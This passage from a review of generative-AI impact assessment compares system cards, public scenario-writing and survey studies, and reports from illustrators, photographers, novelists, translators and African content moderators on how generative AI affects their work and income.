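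The benchmark does include career and finance among its outcomes, and the label described on the project's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, has a line for whether a model promotes productive and meaningful work. The results on learning could also matter to the newspaper's staff. A young reporter who lets the generator structure every story may never learn to structure one herself, which would harm her career even if each story were accurate.

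But the benchmark covers only the work of the person in the conversation. Suppose the newspaper's picture editor asks a model for help with a cover illustration. If the model encourages original ideas, explains composition and leaves the decisions to the editor, it could deserve top marks for creativity, learning and respect for the user's choices. The freelance illustrator who used to draw the covers is not in the conversation, so her loss of work cannot affect the score.

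Anyone can propose new metrics if they support them with peer-reviewed papers or other research findings, so an illustrators' association with good survey data could suggest one. But the metric would have to describe something a model does in conversation, so it could not cover an editor's decision to stop commissioning an illustrator.

### A language-model system card

Developers have released many models since Reuel's team stopped collecting reports in autumn 2025. Their current system cards, documents that describe a new model's tests and safeguards, give some idea of what they consider important now.

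Several sections of OpenAI's card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) concern consumer impacts. OpenAI tests the models' health advice, their responses to people with mental health problems, and their hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. One set of hallucination tests uses cases that users flagged. OpenAI also tests how the models respond to people under 18 and whether they deceive users. These tests cover a wider range of personal harms than Reuel's seven categories, which include neither health advice nor mental health.

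OpenAI also tests for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to bypass a model's restrictions through prompts, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read. These tests are relevant to societal impacts because a successful attack could help a fraudster target thousands of strangers, as well as harm the user. For GPT-6 Astra, a related model, OpenAI reports safer responses to requests for help with fraud and with planning violent attacks.

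Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) also emphasizes severe societal harm. Anthropic released the model for general use with extra safeguards against certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

Some results in these cards are relevant to occupational impacts, although the developers present them for other purposes. Anthropic says in its summary that the model is better at coding and "knowledge work", which a programmer could read as an early sign of which parts of the job are about to change. The newspaper could use OpenAI's hallucination results to estimate how many errors its reporter will find in ten drafts. It would still have to work out how long she needs to find them, which depends on the subjects she covers and her deadline.

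### An image-model system card

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, covers a model that creates and edits pictures. OpenAI identifies greater realism as the new danger, because without safeguards it could make deepfakes of real people, places and events more convincing, including political and sexual images. OpenAI checks both the user's request and the finished picture, and uses separate software to detect harmful material, including sexual content involving children.

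A sexual deepfake mainly harms the person it depicts, who may never have used the product, and a political one may mislead voters. The card therefore goes further than ImpactBench in covering personal and societal harms that a user satisfaction test would miss. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* has a similar emphasis. Under the heading of ethics and content safety, it describes evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce output it shouldn't.

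Two months later, OpenAI released a faster version. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company says that people create 4 billion images a week with its products, and it suggests uses such as animating a brand's mascot or turning a product photograph into a short loop. Illustrators and designers are paid for this kind of work, so the suggestions show that the company has commercial artwork in mind as a market. The number of images is a poor measure of how many commissions illustrators and designers have lost, because most people who generate a picture might never have paid for one. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page describes the system card for the new version as covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Provenance helps readers find out whether a picture is artificial, but it doesn't address the loss of work for people who would otherwise have drawn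 it.

There is a reasonable case for leaving employment out of system cards. Developers write the cards for the day of release, when nobody has yet lost or gained work because of the model, and later losses are hard to trace to a single model. A separate study of many models over several years would examine these effects better. This argument doesn't apply to data workers, who do most of their work on a model before its release.

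### Developers' research on jobs

Developers do take part in separate studies of this kind. OpenAI researchers helped write the 2023 labour-market paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which Bird's list cites as evidence of lost work. They went through the tasks in each US occupation and classed a task as "exposed" if they judged that a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering its quality. They estimated that about 80 percent of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent at least half.

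Weidinger and colleagues list this paper as an example of systemic evaluation, alongside studies of productivity and of the creative economy. It shows that at least one AI company, OpenAI, has studied effects on work. It also shows why an audit of release reports can mislead. Reuel and colleagues had no category for such a study, so it does not count towards OpenAI's scores.

The study is a weaker counter-example to Kieslich and colleagues' narrower claim about what the frameworks emphasise. It is separate from the documents that accompany a particular model, and a newspaper comparing two generators would have no particular reason to look for it. Exposure is also a measure of opportunity, which may be good or bad for the worker. If a reporter can draft a story in half the time, a study of tasks would give the same result whether her publisher let her go home early, gave her a week for an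 investigation, or asked for twice as many stories.

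## What consumers, creators and developers foresee when asked

Kieslich and colleagues recruited EU residents to write short stories about how generative AI might harm the news. These stories are the basis for the claim that earlier frameworks neglect economic pressures and moral trade-offs at work.

### Stories set in 2028

In August and September 2023, the researchers collected 156 stories, 52 each from news consumers, content creators and technology developers. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The news consumers came from the general EU population, because most people there follow the news and the rest still come across it. The content creators worked, or had once worked, in journalism, in creative writing, or in copywriting, marketing and communications. The technology developers worked in information technology.

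Participants had to write a story of about 300 words about a risk or negative impact of generative AI for the news, set five years ahead in the country where they lived. The story needed characters with goals and a plot that led to the impact. The main character had to be a news consumer, content creator or technology developer, matching the participant's own group. Everyone received £11, and the writers of the best tenth of the stories received another £2.

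This method is called scenario writing. Researchers use it to get plausible accounts of how one event could lead to another and what the people involved were trying to do, not to predict the future. Writing a story requires people to decide who let an error through and why, which they can skip when they only list "errors" as a risk.

The researchers removed 20 stories that were not about the news or generative AI, 12 of them by consumers. To try to exclude stories written by a chatbot, they blocked pasting into the text box and looked for four warning signs: a high score from AI-detection software, a writing time under 20 minutes, less than two minutes spent on the instructions, and a resemblance to stories ChatGPT produced from the same instructions. They dropped 17 stories that had at least two of these signs. That left 119 stories, of which 35 were by consumers, 41 by creators and 43 by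 developers.

### Ten themes and three groups

Two researchers labelled the impacts in the same 30 stories, compared their labels and agreed on a scheme. One of them then labelled the rest. The team identified 50 specific impacts in ten themes.

| Theme | Examples from the stories | Groups that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | Harassment with fake images, addiction, a ruined reputation | Mostly consumers |
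| Work | Lost jobs and income, competition with AI, pressure to learn new skills | All three, often |
| Autonomy | Confusion among many AI sources, loss of control over AI | A few consumers and developers |
| Legal rights | Use of a drawing without permission, weak regulation | A few people in each group |
| Media quality | Errors, clickbait, articles nobody has checked | All three; creators raised the most varied issues |
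| Security | Attacks by hackers on news organisations | Mainly developers, but rarely |
| Trust | Doubt about what is real, people giving up on the news | Mostly consumers |
| Politics | Deepfakes, manipulation of voters | All three, often |
| Social cohesion | Polarisation, discrimination, conflict between groups | All three, often |
| Education | Readers who cannot judge what they read | A few people in each group |

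Media quality came up in nearly every story. Kieslich and colleagues attribute the differences between the groups to people's roles. Consumers described how the technology affects its audience, creators worried about the standards of their profession, and developers thought about whether systems are safe from attack. The researchers conclude that an assessor who consults several groups will find more kinds of impact.

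These differences are less certain than they sound, because the researchers do not report how many stories contained each theme. They do list which groups raised each specific impact. Creators raised 12 of the 16 impacts on media quality and developers raised 11, so the two groups were almost equally varied. Security has only two specific impacts, and consumers raised one of them. A consumer also wrote the story that the researchers quote to illustrate the theme, in which criminals hack a radio station.

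Another surprise is that copyright appears in the list as an impact only in consumers' stories. In one, a man called Adam recognises his own drawing and is sure that someone has processed it with AI without asking him. The creators emphasised copyright only afterwards, when the researchers asked how to reduce the risks.

### Pressure and dilemmas at work

Job loss was one of the most common impacts in the whole collection. In one creator's story, a man called Marcos resists AI for years until nobody calls him with work any more. In another, an employee notices that his colleagues no longer try to deliver solid news and care only about publishing first.

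Participants often described a chain of effects. To save money, a news organisation publishes more AI-written articles with less checking. The articles become less accurate and more sensational, and readers stop trusting them. Meanwhile, the staff suffer from pressure or lost income. The table separates the themes of work, media quality, trust and well-being, but these stories connect them.

Some characters also face a moral dilemma. In another creator's story, Alejandro has to choose between writing an article with an AI tool that may be unreliable and doing his own research, which will take longer. Other characters know that the tool may make their work worse but use it anyway, because they fear for their jobs, face strong competition or want to work faster. The reporter with ten drafts to check is in a similar position.

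The researchers also looked at what the characters intended. Some cause harm on purpose, for example by spreading fake news before an election. Others are careless and fail to foresee what the system will do. A third group acts under economic pressure. Each cause needs a different remedy. Training might help a careless editor, but it won't help one who already knows the risk and cannot afford to avoid it.

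After participants wrote their stories, the researchers asked them for remedies. Developers tended to suggest technical fixes and cooperation between engineers and journalists. Some participants wanted to allow only vetted staff to use generative AI, or to ban it from coverage of politics and war. One developer proposed an organisation in which companies and civil society would set standards together. Many stories also include protests or public campaigns. Kieslich and colleagues contrast this collective action with the EU's AI Act, which in their view relies much more on individual rights.

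### The people or the question?

Kieslich and colleagues found five specific impacts on work: competition, job loss, lost revenue, changing job roles and unemployment. The stories from the 35 consumers contain all five, creators' stories three and developers' stories two. This casts doubt on the researchers' explanation that they could identify the economic and moral impacts because they had included creators and developers.

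The list shows only whether an impact came up in a group, so creators may have described job loss more often or in more depth. Moral dilemmas are not on the list. The researchers quote one example, from a creator, but don't say whether consumers or developers also wrote about dilemmas.

The instructions may also have contributed to the focus on work. Participants were offered journalists and news organisations as possible characters, and were asked to write about people with goals in a plot that leads to harm. Stories that follow these instructions are likely to be about somebody at work, and a character with two goals can easily end up in a dilemma. Before writing, participants also read an introduction to generative AI that described problems with accuracy, attribution and bias, and all three appeared in the stories as impacts on media quality.

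The instructions also make it hard to compare the groups. The researchers told consumers to write about consumers, a rule they added after participants in a trial struggled to imagine characters unlike themselves. Consumers may have written about well-being because they worry about it more than journalists do, but a journalist told to write about a reader at home might also have described how the reader felt.

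The comparison with earlier frameworks has a similar weakness. Weidinger's and Bird's teams each covered a technology in all its uses and relied heavily on published research, whereas the stories are fiction by ordinary people about one sector. A study of newsrooms will probably contain more detail about newsroom work than a general list, whoever writes it. Kieslich's team also mentions the expert workshops led by Solaiman, which gave labour and creativity their own heading, but does not discuss that heading when comparing its results with earlier frameworks.

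Kieslich's team did not vary the participants and the task separately, so its study cannot establish which made the difference. A follow-up study could have AI researchers write stories about a newsroom and journalists answer a general question about the risks of language models. If the AI researchers also wrote about quotas and dilemmas, the task would explain most of the result.

*Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It* (2026) extends scenario writing from journalism to legal disputes. It compares legal professionals with other citizens in the EU and the US, and covers benefits as well as risks. Studies of several sectors could show which worries are specific to newsrooms, but testing the claim about frameworks would still require a group of people who write risk lists.

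One question in the news study allows a fairer comparison because all three groups answered it. It asked whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would change what happened in the story. Among creators, 29 percent said it would have no effect, compared with 18 percent of developers and 15 percent of consumers. Some sceptics thought readers would ignore the labels, and others doubted that anyone could enforce the rule. Creators may know better than readers how publishers would respond, but the percentages represent only 11 creators, seven developers and five consumers, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

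### The missing environment and the limits of the sample

No participant wrote about the environmental harms of generative AI, although Weidinger's list and Solaiman's workshops both cover them. Kieslich and colleagues suggest this may be because the public knows little about these harms, as earlier surveys had found, or because the instructions directed participants' attention to the news. An assessor would need to know which explanation is right, because a broader question might help if the original was too narrow, but asking more people won't help if they are unaware of the harm.

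The sample has other limits. Of the 119 participants, 106 described themselves as White, 84 had at least a bachelor's degree, and 46 lived in Poland or Portugal. All said they spoke English fluently. These characteristics can affect the stories. For example, the researchers noticed that people in Poland wrote about Russia's war against Ukraine and connected it with disinformation, but the sample was too small to compare countries properly.

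The group labels are also broad. "Content creators" includes people who once worked in marketing, and "technology developers" includes anyone in information technology, even if they had never worked on an AI model. But a freelance illustrator who had never worked as a writer or in communications would not have qualified as a creator. So the study provides little evidence of how illustrators see their own future, although one consumer imagined it for them.

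The stories are fiction, and the researchers asked only for negative impacts. A story can show how a harm might happen, but not how likely or severe it would be. The researchers suggest that experts or members of the public could rate likelihood and severity in a later study.

### Crowd workers on government algorithms

*Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) had already tested whether people without special expertise can anticipate the effects of software. Nicholas Diakopoulos also worked on the news study, so the two projects are not independent. The data came from a website that helps journalists find stories about algorithms in US government. Up to five paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, reviewed each algorithm. Each worker read a description, rated how far they agreed that the algorithm could harm society, and explained the rating.

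The researchers filtered out explanations that did not answer the question, which left 2,560 explanations of 745 algorithms. They sorted the explanations into 21 topics with the help of software. Three topics are simply positive, neutral or negative verdicts. The others include privacy, bias, health care, efficiency and financial costs.

On average, one reviewer raised about three topics for an algorithm, two reviewers together raised five, and five raised 8.7. These totals support the idea that an assessor who asks more people will find more impacts, though each additional reviewer added fewer topics than the one before. However, the count includes the verdicts, so a reviewer who called an algorithm good after someone else had called it bad added a topic without naming a new effect. The researchers also acknowledge that they measured how many topics people raised, not how useful they were.

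About 43 percent of the explanations mentioned the environment, in striking contrast to the news stories, but the reviewers usually meant something different by it. Many of the algorithms dealt with problems such as pollution, hazardous waste or fire risk, and the reviewers were describing what an algorithm is for rather than the electricity and water that AI consumes. One wrote that only good could come from knowing how polluted the air is. The answers depended strongly on the subject of the question.

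None of the 21 topics is about work, but reviewers still thought of effects on workers. When they considered an algorithm for choosing which factories to inspect, some pointed out that if a factory were closed unnecessarily, its workers could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health could suffer. In the results, these comments count towards the topics of mental health and health care. An assessor who read only the list of topics would conclude that the reviewers had overlooked work, just as the AI Risk Repository's labels can hide occupational harms.

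The crowd's reviews also showed no clear topic for some concerns that appear in academic lists: algorithms that nobody can explain, responsibility for mistakes, and large changes to society. The reviewers had seen only a short description of each algorithm, and nobody had asked them who should be held responsible for mistakes.

### A broader question to the US public

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, asked a much more open question. They recruited 295 people in the US and balanced the sample by ethnic group, age and sex. Participants thought of uses for a general-purpose AI system, now and in five to ten years, and picked the one they expected to bring the greatest change. They described its benefits, the harm it could do if someone misused it, and the harm it could do if it worked badly. They then described the good and bad effects if nobody ever developed this use.

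About a third of participants mentioned economic harm, whether they were considering misuse (32.5 percent) or poor performance (33.6 percent). This category includes lost jobs as well as higher prices and other financial problems. When participants considered the benefits of not developing a use, 17.6 percent named job security. Neither the recruitment nor the question pointed them towards journalism or any other occupation, so people evidently think of job losses without such a prompt.

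Participants mentioned some harms often without considering them the worst. On an eight-point scale, those who foresaw economic harm from misuse rated its impact at 5.4 on average, while those who foresaw physical harm rated it at 6.7. Among social and psychological harms, manipulation, misinformation and harm to mental health were also common, each coming up in about 12 or 13 percent of answers about misuse.

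Mun and colleagues also found that 83 percent of participants favoured developing the use they had chosen, despite the harms they had just described. Opposition was strongest for uses that affect work, at 28 percent. The harm that people expected from going without a use predicted their decision better than the harm they expected from the use itself. Kieslich's participants had no opportunity to compare the two, so their stories can't show whether they would accept the risks for the benefits.

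At most 1.7 percent of participants named environmental harm, such as slower progress against climate change. Only two people named an environmental benefit of not developing a use, such as saving the energy that AI needs. The researchers note that experts discuss environmental harm and data labour more often than the participants did.

The percentages are approximate. The researchers labelled about a quarter of the answers themselves and used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, for the rest. The model's agreement with the human labels ranged from moderate to very high, depending on the question.

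### What people see and miss

The most recent and largest of these studies, *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 960 people in the US in August and September 2025. Participants first gave their general opinions of generative AI, and 43 percent wrote only positive things when explaining what they thought of its impact. Job losses came up in 12.8 percent of the answers, environmental harm in 11.6 percent, and a loss of creativity or critical thinking in 10.4 percent.

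About one in nine of these participants mentioned energy or water without being prompted, so people can raise environmental impacts when the question is broad enough. This helps to interpret the absence of such impacts from the news stories. But this survey took place two years later and on another continent, and Li and colleagues suggest that media coverage may have made people more aware. Both explanations that Kieslich's team offered could still be partly right.

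The survey then gave each participant, at random, one of 24 scenarios the researchers had written about an invented chatbot called Waso. Many of the scenarios were based on real incidents. Half the participants read only how someone was using the chatbot and had to say what could go wrong. The other half also read what went wrong. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

Two of the scenarios involve the same technical weakness, a failure of common sense. In one, the chatbot tells the host of a trivia night that no African country begins with K, and participants expected people to pick up false beliefs. In the other, it suggests a recipe with nuts for a guest who is allergic to them, and participants expected an injury. Participants mentioned similar harms whether or not they had read about the failure, so they were mostly responding to the situation.

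The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so differences between the participants are unlikely to explain this result. It is the best evidence in these studies that the question influences which harms people foresee. It also makes it more likely that the newsroom setting, and not only the choice of participants, produced the occupational impacts in the news stories.

Among participants asked what could go wrong, 27.8 percent mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7 percent mentioned false statements. Very few mentioned how developers collect and use data. Li and colleagues think people notice problems they can observe while using a chatbot and tend to overlook developers' earlier decisions. The few people who did not use generative AI raised data collection more often, and one called the technology a theft of intellectual property.

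This pattern is a reason to be cautious about consulting only users. The study itself leaned towards users, since 93 percent of participants used at least one generative AI tool and most scenarios had participants imagine themselves as users.

### Findings that recur

| Study | Participants | Subject | Work and income | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kieslich and colleagues | 119 EU residents | Harm to the news from generative AI | Job loss among the most common impacts | Nobody mentioned environmental costs |
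| Barnett and Diakopoulos | Paid online reviewers, mostly two to five per algorithm | 745 algorithms in US government | No topic of its own | 43% of explanations, often about an algorithm's purpose |
| Mun and colleagues | 295 people in the US | A use of AI that each participant chose | Economic harm in about a third of answers | Under 2% of answers |
| Li and colleagues | 960 people in the US | Generative AI in general, then one scenario | Job losses in 12.8% of opinions | 11.6% of opinions |

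The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the questions and categories differ. Still, participants in all three studies of generative AI mentioned job losses and false information. They did so in Europe and the US, in 2023 and 2025, and in answer to both narrow and broad questions.

This agreement shows that people widely share these worries, but not that they arrived at them independently. Kieslich's team points out that job losses and disinformation were already prominent in public debate, so participants may have been repeating what they had read. All three teams also recruited through Prolific, whose members spend more time online than many other people.

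Lost jobs were also on both of the risk lists that Kieslich's team criticised, so this finding adds no new category. The more original material describes how the harm happens, such as when an employee decides to use a tool she distrusts because a competitor will publish first. Of the four studies, only the news study asked for whole stories, and only it reports dilemmas of this kind. This supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper, which is that asking people to tell a story about a particular job can reveal pressures that a list leaves out. The storytellers may not need to have that job.

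Data workers are almost absent from the results, and none of the 50 impacts in the news stories concerns them. AI developers have long used Mechanical Turk to hire people to label data, so some of the people who reviewed government algorithms may have been data workers themselves, but nobody asked them about that job.

### When consultation is only for show

Critics of public participation in AI object that the participants in studies and consultations like these are unrepresentative, and that consultation is often a token gesture. An organisation can ask people for their views, claim their support and change nothing, a practice known as "participation-washing". Even a sincere organisation can use people's knowledge without giving them any influence in return.

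An assessor can discover a possible harm if just one person notices it, so the story about Adam's drawing is useful no matter how many participants would have thought of it. But an assessor needs a representative sample to learn how many people share a worry, or whether journalists worry more than readers. Kieslich's study is much better suited to discovering harms than to comparing groups.

Who a study leaves out matters even when the aim is to discover harms. Kieslich's team recommends working with campaign organisations and interest groups to reach marginalised people, who seldom take part in debates about AI. This takes more effort than posting a survey online or simulating these people with a language model. The newspaper, for example, might ask an illustrators' association for help.

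The charge of tokenism is harder to answer with survey data. Participants in the news study received a fair fee, but nobody at a news organisation had to act on their suggestions. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) offers better evidence from 131 projects. It includes a project only if public documents describe a way for affected people, their representatives or front-line staff to influence decisions about an AI system, so surveys that only collect opinions would not qualify.

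Communities led 39 of the projects. In another 26, people helped design the system, and in 22 they helped govern it. Only six were public consultations. Participation can therefore involve more than asking for comments. However, the collection excluded projects in which participants had no documented influence, so it cannot be used to estimate how often organisations consult people with no intention of acting on what they say.

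The projects also differ in when people have a say. Mushkani found that people took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in training a model in only 16 and in developing one in nine. This shortage matters more for the illustrator than for the reporter. The reporter needs influence over how the newspaper uses its generator, which falls under governance. The illustrator may also want a say in whether an AI company can train on her drawings, and it is too late for that once a newspaper has bought the generator.

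The US, the UK, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects in the collection. This imbalance may be partly because the searches relied mainly on English and German sources. Mushkani gave 98 projects the highest grade for evidence and 25 the lowest, and marked 24 as doubtful cases that need further review.

Mushkani proposes a minimum record of participation that would let outsiders examine an organisation's claims. It should state when people took part, which groups they came from, which decisions they could influence and how their views reached the decision-makers. An organisation that consulted people only for show would find the last two points difficult to fill in. Mushkani does not claim that documentation makes participation fair.

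The newspaper could keep such a record for its generator. Before deciding how many drafts a reporter must check per shift, the publisher could ask reporters how many they can check properly. The record would describe who took part, summarise their answers and explain why the publisher chose its number. Readers could tell from the dates if the publisher had fixed that number before speaking to anyone.

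## What affected workers and communities report, and what incident records show

Kieslich's participants wrote about harms that might affect the news by 2028. Illustrators, novelists, translators and data workers have since told researchers, unions and trade bodies what has already happened to them. Their accounts are relevant to the two work-related risks that Weidinger and colleagues labelled "anticipated" in 2021, and include some effects missing from the general lists.

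### Artists and the pressure to use AI

When image generators were new, artists could mostly report what they expected. *Glaze* (2023), a paper on software that protects artists from style imitation, surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists, and 78 percent expected such imitation to affect their job security. More than 89 percent had taken action or planned to. Reducing their online presence would hide their work from clients as well as AI developers, and 55 percent of those who had acted or planned to thought it would significantly affect their careers.

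For *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 professional visual artists, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists, about their experience with generative AI at work. The survey ran from October 2025 to January 2026. They recruited 35 of the artists through a convention and trusted contacts, and 343 through social media. Those recruited through social media first had to show that they were professionals, for example with a portfolio.

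Of the artists surveyed, 54 percent said generative AI had reduced their income and 43 percent were neutral, while 90 percent said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. These findings can both be true, since an artist may notice that clients call less often before her yearly income falls. But the 90 percent figure reflects artists' impressions of the market, which are harder to check than their income records.

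Roughly a third of the artists said that their bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said they did neither. Encouragement was more common in formal employment, where managers expected AI to save time. One artist's boss had said that employees who wanted a future in the company needed to embrace AI, although every department trying it had found that it did some things much worse. Freelancers more often had clients who rejected AI because of concerns about copyright, quality or their own reputation.

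A third of the artists said they now had less time to finish a task, while 65 percent had seen no change. Weidinger and colleagues could support their warning about a faster pace of work only by analogy with factories and warehouses, whereas these artists were describing their own jobs. Fifty-seven percent also said they had less power to negotiate.

Some artists also described the burden of having to prove that their work is human-made. One had seen other artists falsely accused of using AI and now records herself making most pieces. General lists of harms cover audiences who cannot tell whether a picture is real, but an assessor who studied only audiences would miss the time and worry that this doubt causes artists.

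The survey is a poor guide to how many artists have lost income. Its invitation said it was about workplace effects, which attracts people with strong feelings, and 99 percent of respondents disliked generative AI. Most lived in the United States, Canada or Europe. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The survey is better evidence of how generative AI puts pressure on artists. It also includes cases of artists who benefited, such as an illustrator and printer who gained customers because people wanted handmade things.

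### Photographers who lost commissions and earned more

The Association of Photographers, a British trade body with about 3,000 members, surveyed its members in January 2025 and again a year later, when about 600 replied. In both years, 58% of respondents reported losing commissions to generative AI, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. The average loss per person rose from about £14,400 to £34,900.

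PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports, however, that the respondents' income rose by 10 percent over the same year. The number of commissioned images they licensed fell by 65 percent. The figures cannot show why income rose despite this fall. Photographers may have raised their prices or found other work, or those who lost most may have left the association before the second survey. Because a photographer can lose a job to AI without earning less that year, an assessor should ask about both lost work and income.

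The average loss of £34,900 also seems to be based on very few people. PetaPixel gives a total equivalent to $1.4 million, or about £1 million, which at that average would cover only about 29 photographers. Nearly 350 people, 58 percent of the 600 respondents, had lost work, so most of them apparently did not put a figure on it.

The figures for illustrators have similar problems. In January 2026, five British creators' groups reported that a third of illustrators had lost commissions because of AI and that 99 percent of creatives said developers had scraped their work (copied it automatically from websites) without permission, according to MLex's *Generative AI leading to new kind of industrial collapse* (2026). The Stage's *On the brink* describes the report as a call to arms that compiles several organisations' data. The figures do not come from a single survey, and few creators can inspect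 a model's training data to check whether it includes their work.

A survey's invitation can affect who answers. The introduction to the Association of Illustrators' 2026 questionnaire, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, mentions reduced fees, shorter deadlines and unauthorised use of creative work before the first question, and presents the survey as a chance to inform decision-makers. An illustrator whose business has not changed has little reason to respond. Not everyone in the trade is losing work. Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration* quotes someone in the trade whose business was the busiest it had ever been, as well as an illustrator who was thinking of giving up after 16 years.

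These surveys establish that some editors and companies have replaced commissions with generated pictures, but not how much of an illustrator's lower income comes from AI rather than from smaller budgets or more competitors. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow the same illustrators over several years and compare work that AI can easily replace with work that it can't.

### Novelists' consent and their other jobs

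Between February and May 2025, Cambridge researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists and 74 people who work in fiction publishing, including literary agents. Of the novelists, 39 percent said generative AI had already reduced their income, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

Weidinger and colleagues were concerned that a model could write a substitute for a story, but they did not describe another cause of this loss. Some novelists did report competition from generated books. However, the median income of a British author was £7,000 in 2022, and many novelists depend on freelance copywriting or translation to pay for the time they spend on fiction. Collett says that work is rapidly disappearing because of AI. An assessor who asked only whether a model can write a good novel would therefore miss that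 it can stop people from writing novels by taking away the work that supports them.

Novelists also reported problems with credit. Some found books for sale on Amazon under their names that they had not written. Others received bad reviews that confused their characters and appeared to come from AI. These harms can occur without anyone copying a novelist's text, so an entry on copyright would cover them poorly.

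Fifty-nine percent of the novelists said they knew that developers had trained models on their work without permission or payment. The British government had proposed letting developers use texts unless the author opted out, and 93 percent of novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out. Among everyone surveyed, 86 percent preferred that developers ask first and pay. Nearly half of the novelists wanted a union or society to negotiate licences for them collectively.

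These answers concern who decides and who gets paid. A developer may test a model and find that it never reproduces passages from a novel, but the novelist could still object that nobody asked her permission to use the book. She might agree to the use if a writers' society had negotiated the terms, so an assessor who recorded her objection only as "copyright infringement" would misunderstand what she wanted.

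The respondents were less uniformly hostile to AI than the visual artists. A third of the novelists used it, mostly for tasks such as looking up information, and 80 percent of respondents agreed that it benefits parts of society. However, their estimates of lost income are self-reported, and an author may not know why a client stopped sending copywriting work.

### Translators who correct machine drafts

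In a January 2024 Society of Authors survey of British writers, illustrators and translators, more than a third of the translators reported losing work because of generative AI, and more than four in ten reported losing income. Book Business' *Survey finds generative AI proving major threat to the work of translators* adds that 8 percent used the technology because a publisher or other client had asked them to. Weidinger and colleagues had earlier cited forecasts that demand for translators would grow rapidly.

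In November 2025, Bowker and Rodrigues invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional association for translators to complete a survey, reported in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (2026). About 499 people began the questionnaire and 175 completed it. Respondents commonly reported losing work and having clients who insisted on AI. They generally agreed that their work was shifting from translation towards post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine-produced draft.

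The newspaper's reporter has similarly moved from writing to checking. In a British survey that Bowker and Rodrigues cite, translators who did more post-editing considered their pay less fair and felt less well suited to the job. A count of jobs would not show this decline in job quality among people who still have work. The survey does not prove that post-editing caused the dissatisfaction, because translators who were already struggling may have accepted more post-editing work.

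Of the 197 people who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were thinking of doing so and 17.8 percent were undecided. But 44 percent of 307 respondents felt both positive and negative about AI in translation, more than a quarter felt positive, and just over a fifth felt negative. The invitation went to the association's whole membership, which may explain why this sample is less one-sided than those from social media. Translators who felt affected by AI may still have been more likely to answer.

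One question asked translators about their willingness to supervise students on work placements. Of the 48 in a position to do so, 23 were less willing than before or no longer willing, while seven were more willing. Beginners used to learn on simple texts, which clients now often give to machines. The sample is tiny, but a survey of current jobs would miss this impact on people who have not yet entered the profession, and none of the lists discussed earlier includes it as a separate item. The newspaper could see a similar effect if its young reporters learned to write by producing match reports.

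Another limit of the survey is that most questions treated machine translation and generative AI together. Modern machine translation arrived in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, so generative AI may have accelerated a change that was already under way.

### What five content moderators found in their files

Many data workers have signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) that forbid them to describe their jobs. Tech Policy Press' *How NDAs Became the AI Industry's Tool for Surveillance and Silence* reports that interviewers for the labour rights organisation Equidem approached hundreds of workers and found them afraid to speak. Some feared that even talking to a therapist might breach an NDA. In Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), 113 workers in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines described trauma, dependence on drugs or alcohol, and exploitative contracts.

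*Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) draws on documents as well as testimony. Five former moderators in Kenya and Nigeria worked on the study as researchers and co-authored it. They had worked for Teleperformance or Sama, two outsourcing companies whose clients include Meta. Both companies have offices in the EU, so the workers could use the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to request copies of the personal data their former employers held on them. Both companies gave incomplete answers, and the correspondence lasted from November 2024 until March 2025. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or letter of appointment, and two received their non-disclosure agreements.

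The documents gave details that developers' release reports almost never contain:

- **Pay.** Two Teleperformance workers earned 30,000 and 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month, the lower figure being about $230. The two from Sama earned 40,000 plus an allowance of 20,000. Bonuses could add up to 20 percent of salary, but the contracts did not specify the targets.
- **Length.** One Teleperformance contract lasted three months. Sama renewed one worker's contract twice for a year, then for a single week, then for three months.
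- **Duties.** Teleperformance called a moderator a customer service representative, and had told this worker that the job would only involve translation. Sama's description of one worker's duties never used the words "content moderation" and did not mention traumatic material.
- **Silence.** The NDAs covered information about employees and company operations, continued for five years after the job ended, and allowed Sama to seek court orders against former workers.

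The missing description of duties matters most for an impact assessment. Solaiman's workshops and NIST both cover the harm that disturbing material can do to the people who review it. The contracts show that a worker may also have accepted the job without knowing about this material, and may then be unable to discuss it with colleagues who want to organise. Counselling would help with the distress but would not correct either problem.

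Five people cannot represent the industry, and these five belong to a union or have campaigned publicly. Tighanimine and colleagues present their study as proof that the method works. The workers spent part of their time on social media posts, so their contracts do not document how any particular text or image generator was made. The newspaper could not use the contracts to check its own supplier. But the study shows how outside evaluators can get evidence about data labour without a company's cooperation.

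### Data work in richer countries

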